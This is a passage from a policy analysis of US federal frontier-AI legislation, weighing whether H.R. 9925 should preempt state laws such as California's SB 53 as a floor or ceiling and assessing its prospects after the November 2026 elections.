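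The argument from federal expertise is persuasive. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing what Bullock calls a "barebones" framework, and California has no realistic way to demand the detail that other developers provide. The July bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for such frameworks. Only the federal government can readily combine the frameworks with classified intelligence about weapons or foreign hackers.

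But Congress could pass a frontier law for these reasons without cancelling state ones, just as federal and state environmental laws coexist. The case for displacement also depends on state rules getting in the way, and the present frontier laws hardly do. Federal enforcement could also be weak. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. The July bill partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duties, but states could not write stricter ones.

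Fiefia defended his Utah bill as a light disclosure rule, which suggests that Congress can safely exempt the frontier laws from preemption because they require so little. Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute also defended the bill, and David Sacks objected less to SB 53 than to Colorado's act.

The state laws are light, and if a company can comply with SB 53 by writing a few general pages, the public would lose little if a stronger federal law replaced it. Bullock values the state laws mainly as a foundation for stricter ones. A deal that kept SB 53 but barred California from strengthening it would therefore give up most of what he wants to protect.

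Others oppose trading away any state authority. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because the June draft turned what states had treated as a floor into a ceiling. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze. They predicted that the technology industry would "weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Alan Butler of EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption resolve any direct conflicts.

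The prediction about lawsuits was reasonable for the June draft, because no court had interpreted its key phrase. It applies less to the July bill, which lists its subjects and expressly protects child safety rules. But the objection about time grew stronger between June and July. Fiefia criticised the bill in December, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The three-year limit comes from the June draft, while the July clause would last until Congress repealed it.

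Rejecting any trade also has a drawback, because if Congress passes nothing, federal officials will keep improvising under laws not written for AI, as they did with Fable 5. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, left room for a deal. He opposed the June draft's preemption but praised its attention to catastrophic risk, and argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

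Companies and their trade groups object instead that a floor would not give them a single set of rules. Matt Schruers, president of the trade group CCIA, told the December conference that he wanted a harmonised standard for all 50 states, not preemption "for its own sake", and warned that conflicting rules could drive smaller companies out of some markets. Before the event, Broadband Breakfast had asked whether a floor would leave companies with the same patchwork of rules. Schruers's position suggests that he would answer yes, but the published account does not record him rejecting Trahan's version.

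The three frontier statutes share most of their wording, so the current patchwork is small. A demanding federal floor would make most of the shared provisions redundant. It is more reasonable to worry about a future patchwork, because a floor would let any state add its own audit standard or risk limit later.

Schruers described websites that must verify users' ages under one law while another restricts the personal data they may keep. H.R. 9925 explicitly allows states to keep age-verification rules, so even its stricter July version would leave that conflict in place. His example therefore does not help the case against a floor on frontier risk. Preempting frontier laws would do little to resolve the conflicts that most businesses complain about.

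Industry support for a federal bill also depends on what the bill requires. NetChoice, which had opposed state frontier laws, generally supported the June effort but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and to rules on sharing developers' data. In July, Trahan's office published praise for H.R. 9925 from nine organisations, and CCIA was not among them. A company that wanted as little regulation as possible might prefer three light state laws to one federal law under which its model could be suspended.

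### After the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers on November 3, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, and any bill the old one has not passed must be reintroduced. H.R. 9925 was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of September.

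Obernolte hoped to pass a version before Republicans lost the House. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reported on November 24 that House Republicans wanted to approve the summer's AI bill by January 3 and that Obernolte believed negotiators had made considerable progress. The article describes $100 million a year for CAISI, which was in the June draft, so it is unclear whether he meant that draft or H.R. 9925. Either version would override stricter state frontier rules to some degree.

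Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's changes, and Politico reported that she may go ahead without him. In June she needed Republican votes to pass anything in the House, and Obernolte would support the bill only if it included preemption. The election gave her less reason to wait, because from January Democrats can pass a bill there on their own. But they may not all want hers. A commission of House Democrats had said that the June draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment", and party leaders were working on a separate agenda. Changing the federal standard from a ceiling on state rules to a floor removes one of the main Democratic objections.

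Passage would be harder in the Senate. With 56 seats, Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Some Republicans who defended states' rights against the moratorium might accept a federal floor, but others, like Obernolte, want a single national standard.

A bill would then go to President Trump, who does not appear to have said whether he would sign either version. He has reasons to veto Trahan's. Her floor would let states keep regulating AI development, which his March framework asked Congress to forbid, and would preserve stricter rules from California and New York. He might find the federal duties easier to accept, since he signed an accord in September that asked companies for outside audits, and senior officials had discussed licensing frontier models earlier in the year.

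Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. That gives the White House considerable power to bargain for a ceiling, or for preemption of other state laws, in return for Trump's signature.

None of the speakers at the December conference predicted a comprehensive law soon. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one within 12 months, and Butler did not expect a president to sign one in that time. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted it would be comprehensive.

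The states are likely to act in the meantime. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. In Utah, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, four months after the White House called his bill "unfixable". He plans to bring the bill back in the 2027 session, and Utah lawmakers are considering adding mandatory audits.
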